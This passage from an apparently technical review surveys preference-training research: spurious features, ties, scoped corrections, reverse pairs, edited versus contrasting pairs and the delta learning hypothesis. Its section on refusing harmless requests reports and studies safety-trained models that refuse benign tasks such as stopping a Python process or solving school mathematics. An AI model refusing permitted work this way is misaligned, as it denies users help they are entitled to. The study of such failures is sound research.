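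They also tested a shortcut based on style. They inserted an emoji a varying number of times into pairs of safe and unsafe responses, usually more often in the safe response. To make a tie, they paired a safe response with a copy of itself without emojis. When the unsafe responses had more emojis, accuracy was 68.4 per cent with the selected ties and 59.3 per cent with random ones. The theory in the follow-up also shows that some ties can increase a model's overall reliance on spurious features, so adding more ties does not always help.

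### From hotels to real preference data

The follow-up again used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. The hotel data are synthetic, and a correlation of 0.99 is probably much stronger than any between length and accuracy in real answers. The results may therefore exaggerate the size of the effect. Moya and colleagues say they needed this much control because causal and spurious features are entangled in real preference data, which makes it hard to test the mechanism directly. They call evaluation on natural data an important next step.

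Moya and colleagues cite other studies that support the basic worry. In these studies, preference-trained models favour longer responses regardless of quality, or overuse numbered lists and other formatting. Earlier remedies, such as a length penalty, tend to address one of these biases at a time.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that models also learn differences that nobody has identified. It compares DPO pairs in which one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one with pairs drawn from a pool of models and ranked by a judge. The accuracy of the implicit reward during training differed by about 27 per cent between the two methods, and the paper concludes that pairs from two fixed writers contain systematic signals beyond the intended preference. Any habit that distinguishes the writers can predict the label. The machine-made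 news pairs in the study by Karouzos and colleagues carried the same risk. The accuracy gap is indirect evidence, since it doesn't identify the features that the models learned.

The comparison in the hotel experiment also isn't quite fair, because the models trained with ties saw about 2,100 ties in addition to all 5,000 ordinary pairs. Thornley and colleagues reply that more ordinary pairs didn't help the neural network, and that informative ties beat uninformative ones by ten points with the same amount of data. The first reply relies on a different kind of model from Llama. The second is good evidence that the contrast within a tie matters, but it doesn't explain the 13-point gap between uninformative ties and ordinary training. Training Llama on 2,100 extra ordinary pairs would settle whether the extra data explains that gap.

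Finding ties may be the hardest part in practice, since nobody can observe the true value of a response directly. But near-ties seem to be enough. The hotels in the experiment were only nearly equal in value, and near-ties worked in the linear tests as long as the pairs differed far more in spurious features than in causal ones.

Thornley and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark two responses as equally good, or having a model change a response in many ways without changing its quality and then checking the result. Some developers already collect such pairs but throw them away. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that Llama 3's developers discarded pairs with similar responses, while Qwen2's kept only the best and worst of several responses.

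But an annotator's bias can also corrupt the ties. Suppose someone who likes long answers judges a long answer equal to a shorter, more accurate one. Training pushes the margin on that pair to zero, so a model that gives weight to accuracy must also give length enough weight to offset the lost accuracy. The tie would then preserve the bias it was meant to remove. This is a realistic danger, since Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

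A developer who already knows the spurious feature can counter it more directly by writing pairs where the better response has less of it. At a margin of 0.5 in favour of the spurious feature, such a pair pushes back with a strength of 0.622, compared with 0.245 for a tie with both labels. At a margin of 2 the difference is much smaller, 0.881 against 0.762. These pairs keep pushing after the margin reaches zero, though, so too many of them could make the model avoid long answers. Thornley and colleagues also argue that ties can weaken spurious features nobody has identified, as long as the tied responses differ in them, which would be a major advantage over pairs aimed at one known feature. The language-model experiments don't test this claim, since the researchers chose the hotel attributes and the emojis themselves.

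How well the linear picture fits a large language model is also uncertain. Thornley and colleagues accept that training could change what a model believes or how it represents features, as well as how much weight it gives those features. They still think reweighting may roughly describe a short training run, because some evidence suggests that models represent many features linearly, and adjusting existing features may be the easiest way to lower the loss. The toxicity studies by Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues are consistent with this, since they found that DPO worked through many small changes across the network.

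Small changes inside a model can still add up to large margins. The approximation behind the theorem works well for margins up to about 1 but poorly at a margin of 2. In linear tests with larger margins, the formula underestimated the spurious weights. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting which features a model will learn than for predicting how heavily the model will rely on them.

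## Corrections applied where they do not belong

A model can learn the right difference between two answers, rather than an irrelevant feature of the better one, and still apply it too widely. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A developer could train the model with DPO on pairs of such emails, where the chosen response is plain and the rejected one has emojis. Every label would be correct, but nothing in the pairs would show the model that the user still wants emojis in a birthday message to a friend.

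### Holding other answers steady

The emoji instruction comes from *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), a study of this problem that introduced C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), a method for turning one sentence of feedback into a training set. GPT-4 first lists categories of request where the feedback might apply. In each category it writes in-scope prompts, which call for the correction, and near-scope prompts, which resemble them but don't call for it. Out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection of unrelated instructions. For the emoji instruction, the prompts might look like this.

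| Prompt | Scope | Behaviour wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Write an email asking my boss for Friday off. | In scope | No emojis |
| Write an email inviting my sister to dinner on Friday. | Near scope | Same as before |
| Why is the sky blue? | Out of scope | Same as before |

The model answers all the prompts as it normally would. For in-scope prompts, it then revises its answer to follow the feedback, and the revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. For the other prompts, the original answer becomes an example for SFT, so training pulls the model back towards what it already did. The full loss is

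$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{in}}) -\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{out}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] -\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{near}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss on the in-scope pairs. The other two are the SFT losses on the out-of-scope and near-scope examples, weighted by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Stephan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\lambda_1$ to 0.2. Both weights had to be above zero, but raising $\lambda_2$ above 0.1 made the model follow the feedback much less while barely reducing overgeneralisation.

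The DPO term needs some restraint because it aims well beyond the revisions it learns from. Let $\pi^-$ be the model answering normally and $\pi^+$ the same model revising its answers. If $\pi^-$ is also the reference model, the ideal result of the DPO term is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi^-(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 1, this is $\pi^+$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 10. Suppose only two emails are possible, and the model picks the one with emojis 60 per cent of the time normally and 20 per cent when revising. The ratio in the brackets is then 1/3 for the emoji version and 2 for the plain one. Their tenth powers are about 1/59,000 and 1,024, so the ideal model would use emojis about once in 40 million emails. Nothing in the DPO term confines such a strong push to emails for the boss.

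### Two measures of scope

Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with 100 pieces of feedback, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4. Each piece applied only in some contexts.

Two measures compare the corrected model's response with the original model's. The in-scope score is 1 if only the new response follows the feedback, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if both or neither do. The out-of-scope score is the absolute value of the same comparison on prompts where the feedback doesn't apply, so a change in either direction counts against the model. Simple rules scored 14 of the feedback items, such as those about length or particular words, and GPT-4 judged the rest on a scale from −1 to 1.

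To see why both measures are necessary, suppose there are ten requests for emails to the boss and ten for messages to friends, and the original model uses emojis in all twenty.

| Model | Boss emails corrected | Friend messages changed | In-scope score | Out-of-scope score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feedback | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Never uses emojis | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
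| Mostly respects the scope | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 |

The model that never uses emojis would rank first on the in-scope score alone, and the model that learned nothing would rank first on the out-of-scope score alone, where lower is better. The combined score is the average of the in-scope score and one minus the out-of-scope score, so both useless models get 0.5 and the third model scores well above them.

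The next table gives the actual results, averaged over the 100 pieces of feedback. The first two methods keep the feedback in the prompt and don't change the model's parameters.

| Method | In-scope score | Out-of-scope score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
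| SFT on the revised responses | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| SFT with examples where the feedback doesn't apply | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on the in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt worked best where the feedback applied, but it also changed many other answers, even though the prompt included an instruction to use the feedback only where relevant. C3PO's in-scope score was about a sixth lower, but it cut the unwanted change by 70 per cent.

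DPO alone did worse than leaving the model unchanged. An unchanged model should score about 0.5, or slightly less because two samples from the same model can differ by chance. Even if chance accounted for all of the lowest out-of-scope score in the study (0.133), an unchanged model would score 0.43. C3PO's two extra terms also raised the in-scope score, which is odd because a constraint on other prompts would normally compete with the correction. DPO without those terms may have damaged the model's answers in general. Likelihood displacement could cause this, because a revised email shares most of its text with the original, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it.

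The contrast between responses did help once the constraints were added. SFT with the same kind of constraint changed out-of-scope answers about as little as C3PO did, but it scored only 0.367 in-scope, compared with 0.563 for C3PO.

When the researchers trained the model to match its original probabilities for every next token on prompts where the feedback did not apply, it followed the feedback much less on prompts where it did. This constraint was stricter than just having the model learn from sampled answers.

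The test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts, and GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts for both. GPT-4 also judged most of the responses. The results therefore show that the model learned roughly the boundary reflected in GPT-4's prompts and judgments, but not that it would recognise the boundary in kinds of request that GPT-4 didn't generate.

### Right for one prompt and wrong for another

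C3PO uses SFT to keep a correction from affecting other prompts. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, instead use preference pairs to show where a correction stops applying. They observe that a failed response may be a good answer to a different prompt. In one example, the prompt asked which country has the world's largest clock, and the model replied that Russia is the world's largest country. They turned this failure into two pairs, shown here with the formatting requirements and most of the text omitted.

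| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Which country has the world's largest clock? | The largest clock is in Mecca, Saudi Arabia. | The largest country is Russia. |
| What is the largest country by area? | The largest country is Russia. | The largest clock is in Mecca, Saudi Arabia. |

The first row is a forward pair and the second a reverse pair. They have the same structure as the pairs about Sydney and Canberra, where "Yes, you are correct" is the rejected response to one prompt and the chosen response to the other. Most of the failures were less dramatic than this one, and more than half involved format or structure, such as writing three bullet points when the prompt asked for two.

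The researchers had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 answer 2,000 prompts three times each, using prompts with requirements that a program could check. When a response met only some of the requirements, a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a hint and Qwen corrected its own response. This produced 1,443 forward pairs. Gemini then wrote new prompts that the failed responses did satisfy, leaving out responses that were false, unsafe, incoherent or incomplete. After a further check, 282 reverse pairs remained. The researchers trained on the combined set with the ordinary DPO loss.

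Wang and colleagues measured pair accuracy on 146 held-out failures, under both the original prompt and the new one. The table also includes two controls with the same number of pairs. One repeats 282 forward pairs, and in the other, the new prompts reverse the requirement that the response broke, regardless of what the response achieved.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on original prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
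|---|---|---|
| Forward pairs only | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Forward pairs, with 282 repeated | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Forward pairs and 282 mechanical reversals | 95.9% | 32.9% |
| Forward pairs and 282 reverse pairs | 100.0% | 62.3% |

The controls show that extra pairs don't explain the gain, and that the new prompt has to fit the failed response. The result wasn't specific to Gemini's prompts. When another model, Kimi K2.6, wrote the test prompts, accuracy rose from 9.3 to 61.6 per cent. Human annotators checked 200 test cases blind and agreed with the reversed preference in 99 per cent of them.

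The score of 62.3 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but it is well above the 6.8 per cent from forward-only training. Because every margin starts at zero, the 6.8 per cent means that forward-only training pushed the model away from the failed response in 93 per cent of the cases where that response was right, though not necessarily far enough to make it give the wrong answer. With reverse pairs, the average margin per token under the new prompts was 0.011, compared with −0.349 without them. Training with reverse pairs therefore left the model's preferences there almost unchanged on average, which is what a developer should want from a limited correction. However, reverse pairs also reduced the average margin under the original prompts from 0.540 to 0.292, so the correction itself was weaker by this measure.

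Wang and colleagues also tested the model's own responses. Multi-IF is an eight-language test in which users give further instructions over three turns. In the third row of the table, the new prompts are shuffled so they no longer match their responses.

| Training | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.72 | 78.07 | 69.45 |
| Forward pairs only | 87.21 | 75.78 | 66.14 |
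| Forward pairs and shuffled reverse pairs | 87.57 | 77.44 | 68.32 |
| Forward pairs and reverse pairs | 87.93 | 79.15 | 70.48 |

Training on forward pairs alone improved the first turn but made later turns worse, and adding the reverse pairs prevented this. The shuffled pairs, whose prompts made no sense, still recovered about two thirds of the decline on the third turn, so part of the benefit may come from weakening the push against failed responses in general. The training margins fit this explanation, since they averaged 10.71 with forward pairs alone and 6.71 with the shuffled pairs.

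Some of the other gains are small. On IFEval, another test of instruction following, the advantage over forward-only training is 2.9 points in the main comparison but averages only 1.0 over three training runs. More reverse pairs don't always help. With 30 reverse pairs per 100 forward pairs, instead of about 20, the model did worse than forward-only training on IFBench, a test with the same kind of requirements as the training prompts.

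A separate experiment comes closest to a two-sided test of behaviour. The model had to call a software tool with the right arguments, and a wrong argument for one request could be right for another. The researchers counted how often the model wrote the correct call for both requests. Reverse pairs raised this rate from 44.3 to 48.9 per cent, so even the better model got at least one of the two calls wrong more than half the time.

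### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training often causes a more serious overgeneralisation, in which a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, because of the word "kill". Cui and colleagues (2025), cited in *Blind Refusal* (2026), found that models with higher safety scores tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models.

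Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured both sides before and after training. They used SFT to train a version of Llama 3 8B whose safety training had been removed on harmful requests paired with refusals. To preserve its helpfulness, they added about 22,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

As a remedy, they then tried replacing the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples, which GPT-4o made by removing the harmful intent from each harmful request and keeping the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. The training answers to the new requests were helpful. The table gives the results in per cent.

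| Test | Before training | With ordinary instructions | With matched harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench Hard) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Refusals of harmless requests (JailbreakBench) | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| Refusals of school mathematics problems | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The remedy worked almost perfectly on mathematics, but the model still refused more than half of the hardest harmless requests. It also refused fewer harmful ones. The problem occurs with reinforcement learning as well as SFT. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with ordinary instructions, the model refused 98.5 per cent of the OR-Bench requests. The matched requests reduced this to 57.1 per cent, but the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse rose from 8.2 to 25.3 per cent.

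Refusing nearly all mathematics problems is an extreme result, and milder training causes fewer unwarranted refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3 8B and two Qwen models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals. The refusal rate on harmless requests that looked harmful rose to just over 20 per cent.

The harmless examples need to be close to the harmful ones. If they are far apart, the model can learn a boundary almost anywhere between them. When Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the matched requests to be less like the originals, refusals on Koala, a set of everyday requests, rose from 21 per cent to 55 or 60 per cent, depending on how much the rewriting changed. This supports C3PO's use of near-scope prompts.

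Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain why correct labels don't prevent the error. For a harmless request, let $m$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. One small training step on harmful requests changes it by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\mathrm{refuse}} - g_{\mathrm{help}},\; g_{\mathrm{harm}}\rangle$$

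Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_{\mathrm{harm}}$ is the gradient of the SFT loss on harmful requests paired with refusals. $g_{\mathrm{refuse}}$ and $g_{\mathrm{help}}$ are the gradients for the harmless request paired with a refusal and with a helpful answer, respectively. If $g_{\mathrm{harm}}$ aligns more closely with $g_{\mathrm{refuse}}$ than with $g_{\mathrm{help}}$, each step makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless request. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients from different harmful requests were also very similar, so their effects added up.

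Preference pairs can counter this pull directly by making a refusal the chosen response to harmful requests and the rejected response to harmless ones, much as Wang and colleagues do with failed responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) builds its safety data this way, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a similar set for the Apertus model, with 5,088 harmful and 53,184 harmless prompts. The set has fewer harmful prompts because the model already refused most of them after SFT, which left no harmful answer to use as the rejected response.

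DPO after SFT can reduce unnecessary refusals without making a model less safe. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a study of Hausa in which a model refused 40.5 per cent of harmless requests after SFT and 11.0 per cent after DPO, while still refusing every harmful request in the test. The study attributes this to DPO widening the gap between refusing and complying. That explanation is incomplete, because a wider gap on harmful requests does not explain why the model refused fewer harmless ones.

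The wording of the refusals also affects how often a model refuses. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that DPO made its model refuse too often when the chosen responses were human-written refusals, which the model was unlikely to produce itself. Refusals that the model had written didn't have this effect.

A falling refusal rate can also hide failures on both harmful and harmless requests. *EmoRSS* (2026) tests a way to stop models refusing harmless requests from users who express strong emotions. With Qwen3-8B, the method reduced such refusals, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.52 to 2.08 per cent. Some replies also acknowledged the user's feelings without answering the question. They contained no refusal, so a test that only counted refusals would have treated them as successes.

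## How the pair is built: small edits or large quality gaps

Mirror pairs, ties and reverse pairs all add to the training pairs. A developer also has to decide how much the two responses in each pair should differ, and researchers disagree. Some recommend correcting the failure and changing nothing else, so that the model has only the intended difference to learn. Others find that training works best when one response is much better than the other, even if the two share almost no phrases.

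### Edited reviews and their mixed record

The case for small edits comes from text classification. A classifier of film reviews may treat the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review because it appears in many of them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite reviews so that the opposite label applied, with no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a remark about a sports film and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The workers left words like "horror" and "romantic" alone, so these words now appeared in both positive and negative reviews and no longer predicted the label.

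Training on the edited reviews improved the language model BERT's accuracy on new kinds of text. The model scored 85.1 per cent on Amazon product reviews after training on film reviews and their edited versions, compared with 80.0 per cent after training on the same number of unedited reviews. Accuracy also rose by about 4 points on tweets and on Yelp reviews.

The benefit did not extend to natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that classifiers trained on edited data for this task generalised no better than those trained on ordinary data. Joshi and He (2021) explain why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, and an editor makes a true statement about them false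 by changing "eating" to "drinking". A classifier can learn from this that the verb decides the answer. It will then miss the error in a statement about three children, because the number was the same in both versions and seemed irrelevant.

In a linear model, an unedited genuine feature looks just like a spurious one. Joshi and He prove that editing only some of the genuine features can make a classifier worse than no editing at all. In their simplified case, this happens unless the edited features carry at least about 77 per cent of the genuine signal.

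Their experiments showed the same problem. A classifier trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3 per cent on new insertions but 55.0 per cent on edits that added or removed a negation. A classifier trained on ordinary data scored 74.9 and 69.3 per cent on the same two tests. Spreading the same number of examples over more kinds of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset. The edits also strengthened an existing spurious correlation between negation words and contradictions.

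The smallest edits were not always the best. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), looser edits written by a language model beat the crowd workers' edits on most tests with unfamiliar reviews.

### The argument for small edits

Two answers to the same prompt usually differ in length, tone and layout as well as in quality, and DPO can use any of these differences to lower its loss. In the linear theory of Moya and colleagues, a spurious feature that never differs within a pair gains no weight. Making the pair by editing one answer, while keeping its spurious features the same, could therefore prevent the model from learning those features, which is the problem ties are meant to repair.

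In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method called CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). The model being trained answers a prompt, and a stronger model revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GPT-4-turbo as the reviser, and built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts for comparison.

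| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Shared tokens | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | The better of two answers by Llama | The worse one | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | The better of two answers by other models | The worse one | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |

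Stronger Preferred is the most useful control for CLAIR. GPT-4-turbo writes the chosen responses in both datasets, but in Stronger Preferred it writes them from scratch, so the chosen and rejected responses can differ in any way.

The CLAIR revisions were not very small, however. Measured in characters, they differed from the originals only about 12 per cent less than two of Llama's own answers differed from each other. In one example, GPT-4-turbo corrected a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three but also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

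The same study introduced Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a family of losses that control whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. DPO leaves this open, since it depends only on the margin. With $r_c$ and $r_r$ as the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the two main versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_c) + \sigma(r_r)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_c) - \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

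APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. APO-down is meant for cases where the chosen response is worse than what the model already writes, so a developer would not want to make it more likely.

In the earlier example with a margin of 1.3, the DPO loss was the same whether the implicit rewards were −0.5 and −1.8 or 0.5 and −0.8. The APO-zero loss is −0.24 in the first case and −0.31 in the second, so it is lower when the chosen response becomes more likely than it was under the reference model.

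D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama for 18 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it after each on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before training, Llama scored 41.45 per cent, 17 points behind GPT-4-turbo. The table gives the average change in points over the 18 tests, with the best single result in brackets.

| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
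| CLAIR | −1.68 (0.55) | 2.93 (7.65) | −5.22 (−1.05) |
| On-policy judge | 0.56 (4.00) | 0.02 (4.65) | 1.60 (3.65) |
| Off-policy judge | −0.74 (1.10) | −1.99 (0.80) | 0.64 (2.70) |
| Stronger Preferred | −6.94 (−5.00) | −2.72 (−1.70) | −12.51 (−6.50) |

The study's headline gain of 7.65 points, which closed 45 per cent of the gap to GPT-4-turbo, came from the best of 18 versions of the model, chosen by its score on the same benchmark. The average gain of 2.93 points is a better guide to what a developer could expect, and it is only 1.3 points above the best average for the on-policy pairs.

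The gain also depended on the loss. Training on the CLAIR pairs with DPO lowered the average score, and ordinary ranked pairs did better. Likelihood displacement is a plausible reason, since Razin and colleagues found it was worst in pairs whose responses the model represented similarly. On held-out pairs, DPO at first raised the implicit rewards, as APO-zero does, and later lowered them, as APO-down does.

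The comparison with Stronger Preferred is better evidence for small edits. Models trained on the CLAIR pairs scored 5 to 7 points higher on average under DPO, both versions of APO and a paired version of KTO. Under SFT, which uses only the chosen responses, training on GPT-4-turbo's own answers gave scores about 2 points higher than training on its revisions. The advantage of the revisions therefore came from how they contrasted with the rejected answers.

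### Rewriting one disliked passage at a time

CLAIR needs a stronger model to make the edits. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) instead had the model being trained revise its own answers using human feedback. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Annotators read two answers to each question, marked the passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy", and chose the better answer. This took only 9 per cent longer than just choosing the better answer, probably because the annotators had to read both closely either way.

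The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, so each version had one more passage repaired than the last. Each version and the next formed a preference pair. The 277 annotated answers yielded 1,303 such pairs.

The researchers compared these stepwise pairs with several alternatives. For each kind of pair, they tried DPO, a variant of DPO and both versions of APO, and kept whichever did best on separate validation data. People and an automated judge compared the models' answers to held-out questions two at a time, and these comparisons produced Elo ratings. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons.

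| Training | Pairs | Rating by people | Rating by automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on the final rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two answers ranked by an annotator | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer and its final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Sample of stepwise pairs | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise pairs | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

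Human judges rated the model trained on all the stepwise pairs 169 points above the model trained on ordinary rankings, which corresponds to winning about 73 per cent of comparisons. People made only 263 comparisons across all seven models, so the estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 247 points. The automated judge made 2,898 comparisons and found a clearer difference. The models trained on edits had first gone through SFT on the final rewrites, unlike the model trained on rankings, but SFT alone did not improve the ratings.

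The evidence that smaller steps are better than one big rewrite is much weaker. The stepwise model led the full-rewrite model by 22 points with human judges and 12 with the automated one, but neither lead is statistically significant. A full rewrite is also the sum of the same small edits, so we can learn little from the comparison about pairs of independently written answers.

Training on first edits alone did much worse than training on full rewrites, even with the same number of pairs. But the sample of stepwise pairs, which also contain one edit each, did about as well as the full rewrites. First edits likely did worse because they repair only the earliest disliked passage, whereas the sample covers problems throughout the answer. This explanation fits Joshi and He's finding that edits need to be varied.

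CH-Wang and colleagues report that small edits again caused trouble for DPO, which could make the model degenerate catastrophically when trained on the stepwise pairs. APO-down did best on validation data for every kind of edited pair, although it had done badly on the CLAIR data. The right loss evidently depends on how the chosen responses compare with what the model already writes.

### The argument for large gaps

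Small edits make it clear what the model should learn, but someone has to know what to edit. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a difference in quality, which they call the delta, is enough to learn from, even when both responses are worse than what the model could write. The model can learn which direction leads to better answers and then go further in that direction than the chosen response did.

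The pairs came from UltraFeedback, filtered to keep only responses by models weaker than the two Llama models to be improved. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Model in training | Before training | SFT on the chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

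SFT made both models worse because it trained them to imitate weaker answers. DPO on pairs containing those same answers made them slightly better.

Another test used the larger Llama model's own answers as the chosen responses and the smaller model's answers as the rejected ones, so no chosen response was better than what the larger model could already write. DPO raised the larger model's average by 0.4 points, and swapping the labels lowered it by 0.7. These effects are small, but they suggest that the direction of the difference mattered.

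Geng and colleagues ran a toy experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which put an average of 5.9 bold headings in its answers. They trained it with DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. The average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Training with SFT on the three-heading responses instead lowered it to 4.4. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also suggests a risk in correcting a specific fault this way, because a model can overshoot just as badly when the feature is caution or bluntness.

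Geng and colleagues' most practical result concerns Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers built its preference pairs from the answers of large models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues started with the version of Tülu 3 from before preference training, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. They built new pairs without a judge, taking the chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

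A further experiment used all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, with the larger model's answer as the chosen response. GPT-4o scored samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the average scores widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than Tülu, helped less than expected from their score gap.

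Two pairings made Tülu worse than it was before training. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect this hurt Tülu because even the rejected responses were much better than its own, so training pushed it away from good answers.

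### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier that learns to prefer one teacher's labels to another's. Each classifier is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and it is more accurate the closer its direction is to the correct one. On average, training moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. Errors that the two teachers share cancel out, and what remains points partly towards the correct direction. The student improves at first if

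$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle$$

Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines between the correct direction and the directions of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The error vectors $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the parts of those three directions perpendicular to the correct one. The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers. The right side is large if the errors that distinguish the teachers resemble those the student already makes.

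When the teachers' errors are random, the right side is usually tiny, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For example, in more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of such teacher pairs with accuracies of 70 and 60 per cent would improve a student with 80 per cent accuracy.

Language models' errors are not random in this way. If the better writer is also wordier and the student already writes too much, training on the pairs can make the student write even more. A 2026 study of this hypothesis found signs that pairs from two fixed writers contain systematic differences beyond the intended preference. Advocates of small edits try to shrink the same term on the right-hand side by keeping irrelevant differences out of the pairs.

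### Wider gaps and unfamiliar subjects

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the hypothesis on models that reason step by step. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model only on mathematics problems, then tested it on mathematics, science and code, so their study provides more evidence about new domains than Geng and colleagues' did.

The first comparison was between weak and strong pairs. In the weak pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model called s1 wrote the chosen solutions and its 3-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected ones, and nobody checked the answers. In the strong pairs, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both a correct chosen solution and an incorrect rejected one. SFT on the chosen solutions lowered mathematics scores with the weak pairs and raised them with the strong pairs. DPO raised scores by similar amounts with either set.

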